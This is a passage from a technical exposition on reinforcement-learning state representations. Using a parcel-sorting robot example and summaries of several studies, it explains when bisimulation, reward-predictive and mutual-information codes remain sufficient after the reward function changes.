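The limit of 0.45 applies only while the robot keeps its old codes. If the encoder can still learn and the camera still shows colour, training with the new reward can restore colour to the codes. In cell 2, a prediction of 0.5 for going left is too low for red parcels and too high for blue ones. Responding to colour would reduce both errors, so training adjusts the encoder's weights in that direction. After enough training, the robot can earn 0.9 from cell 3. Lehnert, Frank and Littman (2022) also explain in *Reward-Predictive Clustering* that if a representation holds nothing relevant to a later task, the agent has to go back to its original observations and learn a new one.

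Retraining the encoder takes more data than training only the later layers, and it can go wrong when the reward is still changing. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, letting the reward and value errors train the encoder made its codes collapse in four of five runs, and the robot's total successes fell by more than half. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), which covers learning new rewards from people's choices, reports that frozen features gave more accurate rewards when data were scarce, but that fine-tuning a representation learned from several tasks eventually did better as the data grew.

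Old experience helps only if someone kept the original observations. With camera images from thousands of past deliveries, a program can look up each parcel's colour, calculate the delivery's reward under the new rule, and train a new encoder before the robot moves again. If the owner stored only the cell and weight, the program can't calculate the new rewards and a new encoder has no colour information to learn from, so the robot has to collect new experience.

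Some systems store only codes, because images take up more space and are slow to process repeatedly. *SegDAC* (2025) describes an agent that divides each camera image into segments with a frozen, pretrained network and stores the codes of the segments. Training the encoder along with the agent would require storing the full images and running the large network again during training, which *SegDAC* describes as far too slow. The frozen encoder was not trained on the agent's reward, so there is no particular reason for it to drop details that the reward ignores. But any details it did drop cannot be recovered from the stored codes.

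### When memory can restore a distinction

An agent that remembers its past can sometimes tell apart two states that share a code. In the earlier example, where cells 2 and 4 share a code, a robot that remembers going left from cell 3 knows it is in cell 2. But in the parcel corridor, a red parcel and a blue one of the same weight produce the same codes at every step until delivery, so a history of codes contains no more information about colour than a single code.

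Memory helps when the two states tend to follow different histories. Suppose the robot collects red parcels from one hatch and blue parcels from another before it enters the corridor at cell 3. If the hatches are at different distances from the bins, a code that the robot learned while sorting by weight will distinguish the hatches. Red and blue parcels have the same code in the corridor, but a robot that remembers which hatch it visited can still earn 0.9 from there.

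Past rewards can help in the same way. If parcels arrive in batches of one colour, the robot has to guess with the first parcel, but it can tell from the reward whether it guessed right. It can then earn 0.9 from cell 3 with every later parcel in the batch, without seeing colour.

An agent can also act to obtain information it lacks. In a navigation task by Mammadov and colleagues, the student sees only three cells in front of it and has to turn to find out what is on either side. But a robot whose encoder ignores colour cannot learn the parcel's colour by looking from another angle, because the encoder discards colour from every view.

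Training on reward may not teach an agent to remember the answer, even when the history contains it. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested this with hidden automata, simple machines that move between a few states as they read a string of symbols. The agent sees every symbol but not the machine's state. It chooses about half the symbols, the rest are random, and it gets a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state. In one task, the machine ends in an accepting state if the string has an even number of 1s.

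A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, could track the state perfectly when Allchin trained it on the correct answers, but networks of the same kind often failed when they learned from reward. Allchin was particularly interested in automata in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state, so the agent can't wait for a symbol that makes the past irrelevant. In 86 of 103 such automata, a simple classifier could not reliably read the automaton's state from the trained network's internal activity. Most of these agents also earned little reward. So a robot with memory might fail to use the hatch to identify a parcel's colour, even though the information is available.

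### A maze with two reward functions

Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, examined how the reward affects what deep bisimulation keeps. Their agent moved through a two-dimensional maze and observed its coordinates, x and y, along with five random numbers that had no effect on anything. They trained deep bisimulation, using code from its original developers, with each of two rewards:

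- **Both coordinates:** the reward is minus the distance to a goal at (10, 10).
- **Only x:** the reward is minus the distance between x and a target value, so any point with the right x is equally good.

They then measured how much the codes varied with each part of the observation. When the reward depended only on x, the representation became "much less sensitive to y". The theory predicts this because two points with the same x have the same immediate reward and, in open space, the same future rewards for any sequence of moves. Walls could make y matter a little, because they may block the way to the target only at some heights.

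If its owner later sent such an agent to a particular point, the agent might be unable to tell how far up or down to go. The experiment did not test this. Bastankhah and colleagues trained a separate representation with each reward and compared them, but did not freeze a representation and then change the reward. They measured how much the codes varied, not how well an agent could perform with them after a change. A code that varies only slightly with y may still contain enough information for a new network to recover y, given enough data and little noise.

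Deep bisimulation doesn't always discard information that is irrelevant to the reward, as another result from the same maze shows. The codes were mostly insensitive to the five random numbers when these changed independently at each step, but became much more sensitive when each number was related to its previous value, although the numbers still had no effect on the reward. Bastankhah and colleagues trace this to the part of the loss that compares predicted next codes. If the model can predict the noise, two states that differ only in noise have different predicted futures, and the loss keeps their codes apart. The researchers recommend training for empowerment instead, which encourages an agent to gain influence over its surroundings and doesn't use a reward.

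### Testing frozen encoders on new tasks

*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) directly tested whether features that don't affect the reward disappear from the code. Each observation was a 12-by-12-pixel image with one corner patch in one of two states. In some versions the patch determined which action earned a reward, and in others it didn't affect the reward. After training, Pendharkar froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier to read the patch's state from the code.

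When the encoder had learned to predict both rewards and its own next code, the classifier was right every time if the patch mattered for reward. If the patch didn't matter, accuracy was 51% to 52%, about as good as guessing. A separate estimate, which could also detect nonlinear relationships, showed no information about the patch in those codes. The codes had room for it, since they had 128 numbers and the patch needed only one. An encoder that learned to reconstruct the whole image kept the patch in every version.

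Pendharkar never changed the reward after training, but if a later reward depended on a patch that the frozen code had lost, the agent could only guess and would earn half the available reward. The patch was hard to predict because it changed at random or with the agent's randomly chosen actions, so the result may not extend to a detail like the parcel's colour, which stays the same throughout an episode. In a related test without rewards, an encoder trained only to predict its next code lost most of the information about an unpredictable patch but kept all the information about a constant one. So predicting the next code might preserve colour even when the reward doesn't depend on it.

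In *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kim, Lee and colleagues trained encoders on 10 million steps of play from 50 Atari games. Training objectives that involved fitting reward functions improved results in similar games but not in more varied ones. Objectives that captured task-independent information about objects and movement generalised better. Changing the game alters the images and rules as well as the reward, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

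The most direct test of a frozen encoder under a new reward is an older study, *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miahi and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained agents to reach one goal in a 15-by-15 maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching it. The agents saw an image of the maze that showed their own location but not the goal. The researchers then froze the encoder, replaced the value network with an untrained one, and had the agent learn to reach each of 173 possible goals. For comparison, they trained other agents from scratch on the same goals.

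Many encoders that used ReLU, a standard activation function, worked very well for goals similar to the original. For the least similar goals, the same encoders did much worse than training from scratch, and nearly as badly as feeding the image directly to the small value network without an encoder.

These failures don't follow from reward-indistinguishability, because that criterion would keep every location in this maze separate. Suppose two cells gave the same rewards under every action sequence. They would be equally far from the goal, and the shortest sequence of moves from one would also reach the goal from the other at the same time. The last move can enter the goal from only one cell, so the two paths must have met earlier. In a grid, the same move takes two different cells to the same place only if a wall stops the agent in one of them. That cell would be one step closer to the goal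 than the other, which contradicts the assumption.

But the agents were learning optimal action values, which allow more states to be merged. In open space, a cell two columns left of the goal and two rows above it has the same action values as a cell three columns left and one row above. Both are four steps from the goal, and moving right or down from either brings the agent one step closer. If the goal moves to the cell three columns left of its old position and two rows above it, the agent should go left from the first cell and up from the second. An agent whose encoder had merged the two cells could not do this.

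The location might instead have been present but hard for the new value network to use. Wang and colleagues measured how well agents performed during 100,000 steps of learning, which doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. But when the new value function was linear, none of their encoders beat training from scratch, so even the encoders that otherwise helped held useful information in a form that took further layers to extract.

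Some encoders transferred to new goals even after training on a single goal. Wang and colleagues also tried an activation function that produces sparse codes, in which only a few of the 640 numbers are active at once. Almost all of these encoders beat training from scratch, and they did about as well on distant goals as on nearby ones. ReLU encoders with equally long codes still did poorly on distant goals, so code length does not explain the difference.

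## When a representation learned for one reward still serves another

A representation can remain just as useful after the reward changes. If the parcel robot's owner swaps the two bins, so that heavy parcels belong on the right and light ones on the left, a code that holds only cell and weight works as well as before. We can prove this for a family of reward changes. Whether a new reward is likely to fall in that family depends on how the agent chose its representation.

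### A condition that makes reuse safe

Suppose the classes of a representation φ form a bisimulation for the old reward function. Any two states in the same class then give the same immediate reward for each action and have the same probability of moving into each class. Now the designer introduces a new reward function R′ and leaves the environment alone. The representation is still sufficient if R′ is constant within each class:

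R′(s, a) = R′(t, a) for every action a, whenever φ(s) = φ(t)

To prove this, we recheck the two conditions for a bisimulation. The reward condition holds for R′ by assumption. The transition condition still holds because it involves only the transition probabilities and the classes, which haven't changed. The classes are therefore a bisimulation for R′ too, and we have already shown that bisimulation classes are sufficient. An agent that plans or runs Q-learning on the old codes can find an optimal policy for R′, although it has to learn new values first.

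The designer can also change the discount factor, because it appears in neither condition. The transitions can change too, as long as states in the same class still have equal probabilities of entering each class. If the robot's moves start to fail one time in ten, its cell-and-weight classes still form a bisimulation, but they no longer do if moves fail more often with blue parcels than with red ones.

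Scaling or adding rewards that meet the condition gives another reward that meets it. The robot has 12 states and two actions, so its owner can set 24 numbers in a reward function. If states in the same cell-and-weight class must have the same reward for each action, the six classes leave only 12 numbers to set. Merging more states leaves fewer numbers to set, so the representation is guaranteed to serve fewer rewards.

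### Changes to the parcel robot's reward

The table compares two codes under four new rewards. One records cell and weight, which gives six classes. The other records only weight, which was enough to choose the best action when the robot sorted by weight.

| New reward | Constant within the six classes? | Are the six classes enough? | Are the two weight classes enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins reversed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
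| Each move costs 1 and deliveries earn nothing | Yes | Yes | No |
| The left bin pays 1 for red and 2 for blue, and the right bin pays nothing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sorting by colour | No | No | No |

When each move gives a reward of −1, the robot should go to the nearest bin. The six classes identify its cell, so it can use them to do this. The weight alone doesn't distinguish cell 2 from cell 4. If the robot always goes left, its return is −1 from cell 2 and −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71 from cell 4, an average of −1.855, compared with −1 when it uses the six classes. Always going right gives the same average as always going left, and choosing at random does worse.

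The cost is the same in every state, so it is constant within each of the two weight classes, but that is not enough by itself. The classes fail because they are not a bisimulation. Going left from cell 2 ends the episode, but going left from cell 4 leads to cell 3.

Even classes that preserve the value of every action can fail in this way. In an earlier example, one state led to a single reward of 0.9 and another to 0 followed by 1, and the two had the same value. If every move earns a reward of 1 instead, the states are worth 1 and 1.9. An agent that plans with the two states merged can't tell which one to move toward.

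The third row shows that the condition isn't necessary for reuse without loss. Going left from cell 2 gives a reward of 1 with a red parcel and 2 with a blue one, so the new reward differs within a class. A robot that can't see colour estimates 1.5 for both, which is always wrong. But it can still follow the best policy, which is to go left with every parcel. Reuse loses no reward whenever some optimal policy for the new reward acts the same way in merged states. The condition guarantees that such a policy exists, but one can also exist when the condition fails.

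### Choosing a representation for prediction or for reward

*Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and Frank, 2020) compares reusing a reward-predictive representation with reusing a reward-maximising one, which only has to support a good policy in the task at hand.

They illustrate the difference with the "column world", the three-by-three grid from earlier, where three classes, one for each column, are enough to predict every reward. Moving right is always the best action, though, so a single class is enough for a good policy. An agent that averages over all nine cells estimates a reward of ⅓ for moving right and zero for the other moves. In a second task, a different column gives the reward and the barrier is in a different place. The agent now has to know its column to choose between left and right, so the three classes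 still work but the single class doesn't.

Lehnert and colleagues then tested the idea without relying on any particular learning algorithm. Nine states can be grouped in 21,147 ways, and they tried all of them. For each grouping, they built the merged MDP for one randomly chosen task and solved it. They scored the grouping by the reward its policy earned over 20 runs of ten steps and, separately, by the error in the merged MDP's reward predictions along 20 random walks of ten steps. Finally, they measured how much reward the best 5% of groupings by each score earned in the other tasks.

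They did this with three sets of tasks. The first consisted of column worlds. The second had 100 random tasks, which they made by generating three-state MDPs and expanding each to nine states with the same hidden grouping. The third combined two reward locations with four wall arrangements in a grid, where no cells could be merged without losing information.

In all three sets, Lehnert and colleagues found that the groupings with the lowest prediction error earned more on average in new tasks than the groupings that had earned the most in the original task. This remained true when they considered only groupings with three classes.

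In the column worlds and random tasks, every task in a set shared one grouping, so the old classes were certain to suit the new rewards. The tests show that an agent is more likely to find the shared grouping from a single task if it looks for accurate predictions than if it looks for high reward. They can't show how often tasks outside the laboratory share a grouping. Lehnert and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments except the walled grids assume a hidden grouping of this kind.

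The walled grids are therefore the more demanding test. Reward-predictive groupings still did better there, but with only three classes their advantage shrank, and neither kind of grouping supported an optimal policy. Lehnert and colleagues explain that an agent navigating a grid needs to know where it is. Groupings that merge only neighbouring cells approximately preserve the agent's location, and some groupings with six or seven classes came close to optimal.

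This suggests another reason for the advantage when the number of classes wasn't fixed. Predicting rewards along a random walk requires a fairly precise location, so the groupings with low error probably had more classes. They may have transferred better partly because they merged fewer cells. Keeping all nine cells separate always allows an optimal policy, but then the agent can't apply what it learns in one cell to another. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong describe a similar trade-off for neural networks, where a code that can reconstruct the whole input is reusable but can also store distracting details.

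### Learning several tasks in a row

An agent that meets many tasks may need more than one grouping of states, and has to work out which one fits each task. Lehnert and colleagues tested this with sequences of 20 tasks. Each task had three underlying states, and the agent had to find the action that led from each state to the next. The action labels and the rewarded move changed at random from task to task. Each task expanded the three states to nine, using one of two hidden groupings. One grouping applied in about 75% of tasks and the other in the rest.

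The agent kept a collection of groupings, each with three classes. Before task t, the prior probability of reusing a grouping that had served c earlier tasks was

c / (t − 1 + α)

and the probability of adding a new one was α / (t − 1 + α). With α = 1, for example, a grouping that had served seven of the first ten tasks had a prior probability of 7/11 on the eleventh, and a new one had 1/11. The agent combined this prior with a score for how well each grouping suited the current task. In one version the score measured prediction error, and in the other it measured how much value the agent would lose by using the grouping.

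Across 100 such sequences, the agent that scored groupings by prediction needed only two groupings, and it correctly estimated how often each one applied. The agent that scored them by reward needed at least four or five to perform optimally, and with some settings it stored a new grouping for almost every task. Both agents could earn the maximum reward because they had full knowledge of each task's transitions and rewards and faced no penalty for finding a new grouping.

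In a second experiment, Lehnert and colleagues had the agents learn by trial and error in two mazes of 100 cells. The mazes were mirror images, so the best action was different in every cell. They added an irrelevant detail to each maze. In some tasks, every cell was randomly light or dark. In others, the cells in the right half were randomly red, green or blue. Either change doubled the number of states to 200. The agent saw each state only as a number from 0 to 199, with nothing to show which numbers meant the same cell.

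There were five tasks, with 200 episodes of learning in each:

| Task | Maze | Irrelevant detail | Grouping the reward-predictive agent used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Light or dark | None yet |
| 2 | B | Colour | None yet |
| 3 | A | Light or dark | From task 1 |
| 4 | B | Light or dark | From task 1 |
| 5 | A | Colour | From task 2 |

On the first two tasks, the reward-predictive agent learned no faster than ordinary Q-learning. From the third task on, it identified within a few episodes which grouping to reuse, and so learned faster. The reward-maximising agent merged states with similar optimal action values. It reused a grouping only in task 3, which was identical to task 1.

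Cells with the same action values in one maze can have different action values in its mirror image, so the reward-maximising agent's classes applied to only one maze. A cell's light and dark versions are bisimilar in both mazes. But the light-or-dark grouping didn't help in the coloured mazes, and Lehnert and colleagues note that their representations don't generalise to arbitrary tasks.

### Successor features

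Several earlier methods for carrying knowledge from one reward to another reuse successor features, which are predictions of what the agent will encounter under a given policy. Successor features generalise an idea that Peter Dayan published in 1993. We start with a code φ for each state, written as a list of numbers. The successor features of a state and action are the expected discounted sum of the codes along the agent's path:

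ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

The agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy π. With one-hot codes, where a single 1 marks the current class, ψ adds up the agent's visits to each class, with later visits discounted. If the reward at each step is a weighted sum of the numbers in the code, with weights w, the value of the policy is the same weighted sum of the successor features:

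Q^π(s, a) = w · ψ^π(s, a)

Suppose the parcel robot always goes left and starts in cell 3. Counting each cell as the robot enters it gives a discounted total of 1 for cell 2, 0.9 for the left bin and 0 for everything else. When the reward for the left bin is 1, the policy's value is 0.9. If the owner raises that reward to 5, the robot can compute the new value, 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, without more experience.

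But the totals describe only one policy. If the owner rewards deliveries to the right bin instead, the product is zero. That is correct for a robot that always goes left, but it doesn't show that going right would be better. The totals also become wrong if the robot's moves start to fail. Lehnert and colleagues note in *Reward-Predictive Clustering* that an agent has to relearn its successor features if the reward moves to a place it rarely visited before. The robot's cell-and-weight classes remain valid through all these changes because they record only which states are alike, not where the robot tends to go.

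Successor features can still help an agent find the classes. Lehnert and Littman prove that a one-hot code merges only bisimilar states if a linear model can predict both the rewards and the successor features exactly from the code alone. This needs to be checked for only one policy, as long as that policy depends only on the code. The agent can then keep the classes for the next task and discard the successor features.

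The maze experiment compared the two kinds of reuse. An agent that started each new maze from its old successor features did worse over the sequence than one that reset them every time. The old features helped only in task 4, the only task with the same irrelevant detail as the task before it.

Lehnert and colleagues also compared reusing classes with reusing successor features on a simulated guitar. A guitarist can play the same note at several places on the fretboard, so positions that produce the same note form a natural class. The agent chose one of 12 notes at each step and received a reward of -1 for each wrong choice. It had to learn the scale C-D-E-F-G-A-B and then A-B-C-D-E-F-G, which changed the rewards, the transitions and the best policy. In the run they show in detail, the agent that reused its classes could play the second scale after ten episodes, while the agent that reused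 successor features could not. The tasks again share a grouping, but this one comes from the instrument, because positions that produce the same note are interchangeable in any scale.

### Finding reusable classes from images

These experiments used small tasks in which the agent could store a separate entry for every state. *Reward-Predictive Clustering* extends the approach to images. The method follows the earlier splitting procedure, but after the first round it splits any class whose states have different successor features. A neural network predicts the rewards and successor features, so the method can compare states even if the data don't include every action in every state.

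Lehnert and colleagues prove that the method finds the fewest classes that meet its criterion if the prediction errors are small enough and the discount factor for the successor features is below ½. In their experiments, much higher discount factors also worked. When outcomes depend on chance, the method is stricter than their description of it as merging all states with the same expected rewards. It separates states that differ in their probability of entering any class, because their successor features also differ. It would separate s from s′ in the earlier counterexample, so its classes are suitable for the reuse condition.

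One test of the method used a combination lock with three dials. The agent saw the lock as three images of handwritten digits and chose which dial to turn. The lock opened when the left and centre dials both showed 9. The right dial was broken and spun at random. From 10,000 recorded episodes of random actions, the method found exactly 100 classes, one for each combination of the left and centre digits.

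Lehnert and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained only a final linear layer on three modified locks, using handwritten digits that the encoder had not seen:

| Modified lock | What changed | Do the old classes still fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped digits | One action swaps the left and centre digits, and the lock opens at 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Reversed dial | The centre dial turns the other way, and the lock opens at 7 and 4 | Yes |
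| Broken left dial | The left dial spins at random, and the lock opens when the centre and right dials show 9 | No |

Over 20 runs on each lock, the agent with the frozen encoder earned more reward per step than an agent that learned from scratch. A third agent started with all the weights of a network trained to open the original lock and kept adjusting them. It did worse than the agent that learned from scratch, because it began by repeating its old solution and had to unlearn it.

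The frozen encoder helped most on the lock with the broken left dial, which Lehnert and colleagues had not expected. The code left out the right digit, which the lock now depended on, but kept the centre digit. The agent learned to turn the centre dial to 9 and then keep turning the right dial until the lock opened. This is another case in which a reward breaks the condition and the agent finds a good policy anyway. The policy worked because the lock opened as soon as the right digit came up. If the agent had to stop turning and pull a handle, it would need to see the right digit to know when to stop.

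### Combining what several tasks require

If a designer has examples of the tasks an agent is likely to face, the agent can keep every detail that matters in any of them. Walsh and colleagues propose a method of this kind, the General Abstraction Transfer Algorithm, or GATA. It applies to states that consist of separate variables, such as cell, weight and colour, and has five steps:

1. Solve a number of sample tasks.
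2. Merge states in each task according to one of the five kinds of abstraction.
3. Find the variables that each task's abstraction needs.
4. Keep every variable that at least one task needs.
5. Use only those variables in the new task.

GATA keeps the cell, the weight and the colour if the parcel robot's samples include sorting by weight and sorting by colour, but drops colour if they include only sorting by weight.

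GATA reuses the choice of variables, not the old values. Walsh and colleagues argue that old values often give the agent only a head start, since it still has to plan or learn in the new task, and that these values may depend heavily on the size of the problem. Finding which variables to ignore can take a lot of work, because most kinds of abstraction require the agent to solve the sample tasks first. The work is worthwhile if the agent can then ignore those variables in many later tasks.

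Walsh and colleagues state that each kind of abstraction keeps its planning and Q-learning guarantees in the new task if there are many sample tasks. In the grid with the Counter and Color variables, the abstraction that preserved only the best action kept just the agent's horizontal position. It reduced the state space the most, but planning with it gave a poor policy in the new tasks. The abstraction that also preserved the best action's value kept both coordinates, and planning with it worked.

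GATA needs many samples because it can't keep a variable that none of them required. Suppose one task in twenty involves sorting by colour. If the designer samples 20 tasks at random, there is a 36% chance that none of them will involve it. With 100 samples, the chance is 0.6%. Walsh and colleagues warn that the chosen variables may be insufficient if there are few samples or the new task is rare.

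### Deep bisimulation and unseen rewards

Zhang and colleagues make a similar claim about the codes that deep bisimulation learns from a single reward. The causal ancestors of a reward are all the variables that affect it, directly or through other variables. When the parcel robot sorts by weight, the cell and the weight are causal ancestors of the reward and the colour is not. According to their theorem, a code whose distances match the bisimulation distances contains information about all the causal ancestors. They conclude that the code will also serve any new reward that depends only on some or all of these ancestors.

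This conclusion is too strong. The proof shows that a change in a causal ancestor can alter the bisimulation distance, but not that every change does. Suppose the robot's parcels have various weights, and any parcel of 10 kg or more counts as heavy. Parcels of 6 kg and 8 kg are both light, so they earn the same rewards and an exact bisimulation code merges them. If the owner lowers the limit to 7 kg, the new reward has the same causal ancestors, but the robot should now take the two parcels to different bins. The old code still works only if the new reward is constant within each class, and having the same ancestors does not ensure this.

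Zhang and colleagues tested their claim on a simulated two-legged robot, which the agent saw in images with moving circles in the background. They trained an encoder while the robot learned to walk, froze it, and used it to train new agents to make the robot stand and run. For comparison, they trained agents directly on the images and agents with a frozen DeepMDP encoder. They ran each method ten times and took the results to confirm that the frozen representation was sufficient for the new rewards.

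The new tasks were similar to walking, since a robot has to stay upright to walk, and running uses the same joints at a higher speed. The test also measured how well agents learned in a limited number of steps, which can show that a code is useful but not that it still allows the best possible policy. A walking encoder may well merge some states that matter for running, since its training data come mostly from a robot moving at walking speed. Zhang and colleagues do not expect the encoder to work for picking up objects, because objects are unlikely to affect a reward for walking, so the code would leave them out.

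## Representations meant to serve many reward functions

No representation that merges states works for every reward function, so a designer who wants one representation for an agent whose rewards aren't yet known has to rule some rewards out before merging any states. Many methods do this implicitly by replacing the reward with another training target, such as the next state or the agent's own action. The representation can then drop any information that doesn't affect that target.

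### Why no merge suits every reward

The harmful reward we constructed earlier depended on both the state and the action, but a reward that depends only on the state can also separate any two states. Let the reward be 1 in state s and 0 everywhere else. An agent in s gets the reward immediately. An agent in another state t needs at least one step to reach s, so V*(t) is at most γV*(s). The two values differ, so a representation that preserves optimal values for every reward of this kind can't merge s and t.

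An agent can make the right choice even when its values are wrong. Suppose a screen shows a new coin toss at every step, and the toss affects nothing else. If the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the screen shows heads, the heads and tails states have different values, but the agent loses nothing by ignoring the screen because it has no decision to make about the toss. If it instead gets 1 for naming the side shown, it gets only half the reward on average if it ignores the screen.

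### Two rewards and their sum

A designer could instead list the likely rewards and check a representation against each one. This is not enough if the agent may later face a combination of those rewards.

Suppose two bits appear after the agent leaves its starting state. The bits match if it started in s (00 or 11) and differ if it started in s′ (01 or 10), with both outcomes equally likely in each case. The agent sees the bits and can then take a payoff or decline it and get nothing. There is no discounting.

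If the payoff is the first bit minus ½, the agent should take it when the first bit is 1. This happens half the time from either state and pays ½, so both states are worth ¼. The same is true if the payoff is the second bit minus ½. But if the payoff is the sum of these two, it is 1 for 11, −1 for 00, and 0 for 01 or 10:

| Payoff | Value of s | Value of s′ |
|---|---|---|
| First bit minus ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
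| Second bit minus ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Sum of the two payoffs | ½ | 0 |

The states s and s′ are bisimilar under each of the first two rewards alone, so merging them is safe for either reward, but it is not safe for the sum. A method like GATA, which keeps every variable that at least one sample task needs, could wrongly merge the two states. If a variable in the starting state records whether the bits will match, GATA could drop it because neither of the first two tasks needs it.

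We can fix this by comparing the rewards jointly, starting the splitting procedure with groups of states that have the same pair of rewards for every action. This puts the four combinations of bits in separate groups, and the next round separates s from s′. The final classes are a bisimulation for both rewards at once, so by the earlier reuse condition they also work for every weighted sum of the two.

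### Choosing a list of outcomes

Vereecken and colleagues also describe rewards as weighted sums. The weights apply to outcomes such as landing on a green or a red tile. In one example task, a green tile gives a reward of 10 and a red tile gives -10, while in another the red tile gives only -1. Their representation merges two states if each action sequence leads to the same expected outcomes at every step from either state.

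When rewards are weighted sums of listed outcomes, states with the same outcomes in a deterministic environment have the same rewards whatever the weights are. Grouping these states together therefore works for every such reward, although the agent needs a new policy when the weights change. The grouping can fail for a reward that depends on anything else. For example, if the parcel robot's listed outcomes are "heavy parcel in the left bin" and "light parcel in the right bin", the representation drops colour and can't support sorting by colour.

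The guarantee also fails when outcomes are uncertain. In the two-bit example, let the outcomes of taking the payoff be the first bit minus ½ and the second bit minus ½. Each has an expected value of zero from both s and s′, so the representation merges the two states. Vereecken and colleagues give a similar example with two tasks, in which an optimal policy for the first task earns 1 in the second, where the best policy earns 2. They consider such cases contrived and doubt they are common.

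In practice, exact matches are rare. Vereecken and colleagues show two small grids with the same start and goal, where one grid has extra obstacles. The obstacles change the results of some action sequences from every state, so no state in one grid matches a state in the other. Comparing only shorter sequences produces more matches but gives up the guarantee. Vereecken and colleagues use this coarser representation for reusable routines called skills. Skills learned from demonstrations considerably sped up learning in new tasks.

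### Predicting the next state

The agent's own future is a target that needs no list of outcomes. In *Which mutual information representation learning objectives are sufficient for control?*, Rakelly (2022) examines three such targets. Each trains the encoder to maximise mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The encoder learns without rewards, from recorded experience that covers every state. Rakelly counts a target as sufficient only if every representation that maximises it can express the optimal action values for all reward functions.

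In the table, Z is the current code, A is the action and Z′ is the next code. The inverse target can also use a code from several steps later.

| Target | Quantity to maximise | Sufficient? | What it may drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | I(Z′; Z, A) | Yes | Details that can't be predicted and don't affect later states |
| Inverse | I(Z′; A given Z) | No | Details the agent can't influence |
| State-only | I(Z′; Z) | No | Differences in what each action does |

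The forward target keeps a parcel's colour, because a parcel that is red now will still be red at the next step. A robot that learned its code this way could later sort by weight or by colour. But the code also keeps everything else that is predictable. In Rakelly's driving example, that includes objects far from the road.

The guarantee covers rewards that depend only on the state an action leads to, but not every reward that also depends on the action. For example, a code learned with the forward target can omit the coin on the screen, because earlier codes and actions don't predict the toss, and the toss doesn't predict anything later. An agent whose code omits the coin can't name the side shown. Pendharkar's encoder lost an unpredictable image patch in much the same way when it learned only to predict its next code.

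Rakelly's counterexample for the inverse target is a car approaching a traffic light. The car's movement shows whether it stopped or went, whatever colour the light was, so the code can omit the light, and then the car can't obey it. Training the code to predict the immediate reward as well doesn't help, because states with different lights have the same immediate reward.

The state-only target fails because it ignores the action. In another of Rakelly's examples, a car must make one left turn and one right turn, in either order, to reach a city. After the first turn, it is in one of two states that require different second turns. If the recorded driver turned at random, merging these two states loses no information about the next code, but the current code no longer shows which turn remains.

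Rakelly tested the forward and inverse targets on a game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The agent can't influence the fruit, so a code trained on the inverse target need not represent it. With a frozen encoder, the agent learned more slowly and reached a lower final score under the inverse target than under the forward one. A network trained to predict the fruit's position made large errors from the inverse code but was accurate from the forward code. Adding random coloured circles to the background widened the gap in scores, and an agent that learned directly from these images made no progress.

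### Keeping what affects the agent's control

The inverse target is appealing because it discards background details. One of its weaknesses is that it captures only short-term effects. For example, a wall affects the agent's next move when the agent is beside it, but not when the wall is three steps away.

Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, extend its range with a method called action-bisimulation. They first train an encoder ψ to infer the action from two consecutive states, with a penalty that keeps its code small. They then use ψ in place of the reward in a bisimulation distance:

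d(s, t) = (1 − c) ‖ψ(s) − ψ(t)‖₁ + c E[W(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a))]

W is the Kantorovich distance, c sets how much later differences count, and the expectation is over random actions. If the agent can get beside a wall in a few moves, ψ differs there, and the second term carries that difference back to earlier states. When the agent could not leave a corridor, the learned code responded to obstacles inside the corridor but not to those outside it.

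Rudolph and colleagues prove that, if the recorded actions were random, an exact code contains no information about features that neither affect the agent's control nor respond to its actions. Such a code therefore can't represent many ordinary rewards. A parcel's weight doesn't affect how the robot moves, so the code drops weight along with colour, and the robot can't sort by either. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a goal that appears in the image but that the agent can't move.

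The code may also lose things the agent does control. If a corner of the screen displays the last action, ψ can encode the action from there and leave out the agent's position.

In four simulated navigation environments, agents that started from an action-bisimulation encoder learned faster than five alternatives, especially with distracting videos in the background. Their final scores were close to those of agents that started from ψ alone (0.775 and 0.772, respectively, in a photorealistic building simulator). Rudolph and colleagues let the encoder keep changing while the agent learned from reward, so training could restore missing details. The results therefore show that the encoder was a good starting point, but not that its original representation was sufficient.

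Empowerment uses the agent's influence in another way. It is high when the agent has many ways of behaving that lead to reliably different futures. Bastankhah and colleagues define it as the largest possible mutual information between a skill, which here means one of the agent's policies, and a future state:

empowerment(s₀) = max I(skill; future state | s₀)

The maximum is over how often the agent chooses each skill. In practice, a network learns to predict the skill from the starting state and a later state, and the agent learns skills that make these predictions accurate. Bastankhah and colleagues study how this network must encode the two states.

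The forward representation, which encodes the starting state, groups states by what the agent can do next. The backward representation, which encodes the later state, groups states by how the agent could have reached them. For example, suppose chance decides whether the agent finds a door locked or open. Both states come about in the same way, so they have the same backward code, but only the open door lets the agent through, so their forward codes differ. Bastankhah and colleagues calculated that, in a small example, forcing both codes to merge the same states reduces empowerment from one bit (0.69 nats) to zero.

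Both codes can ignore features that the agent can't influence and that don't influence anything it controls. Ideally, they would keep everything else, but Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the codes don't always do so, even when the agent uses them together. They also give conditions under which the backward code alone is enough. The part of the environment that matters for control must be deterministic, and for any two of its states there must be a starting state from which the agent can reach either one in exactly n steps. The backward code then supports any reward that depends only on the part of the state that matters for control.

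The traffic light falls outside this guarantee if the only penalty for ignoring it is a fine. The car moves the same way whatever the colour, so the light is irrelevant to control even though it determines the reward. If a red light physically stopped the car, the code would have to include it.

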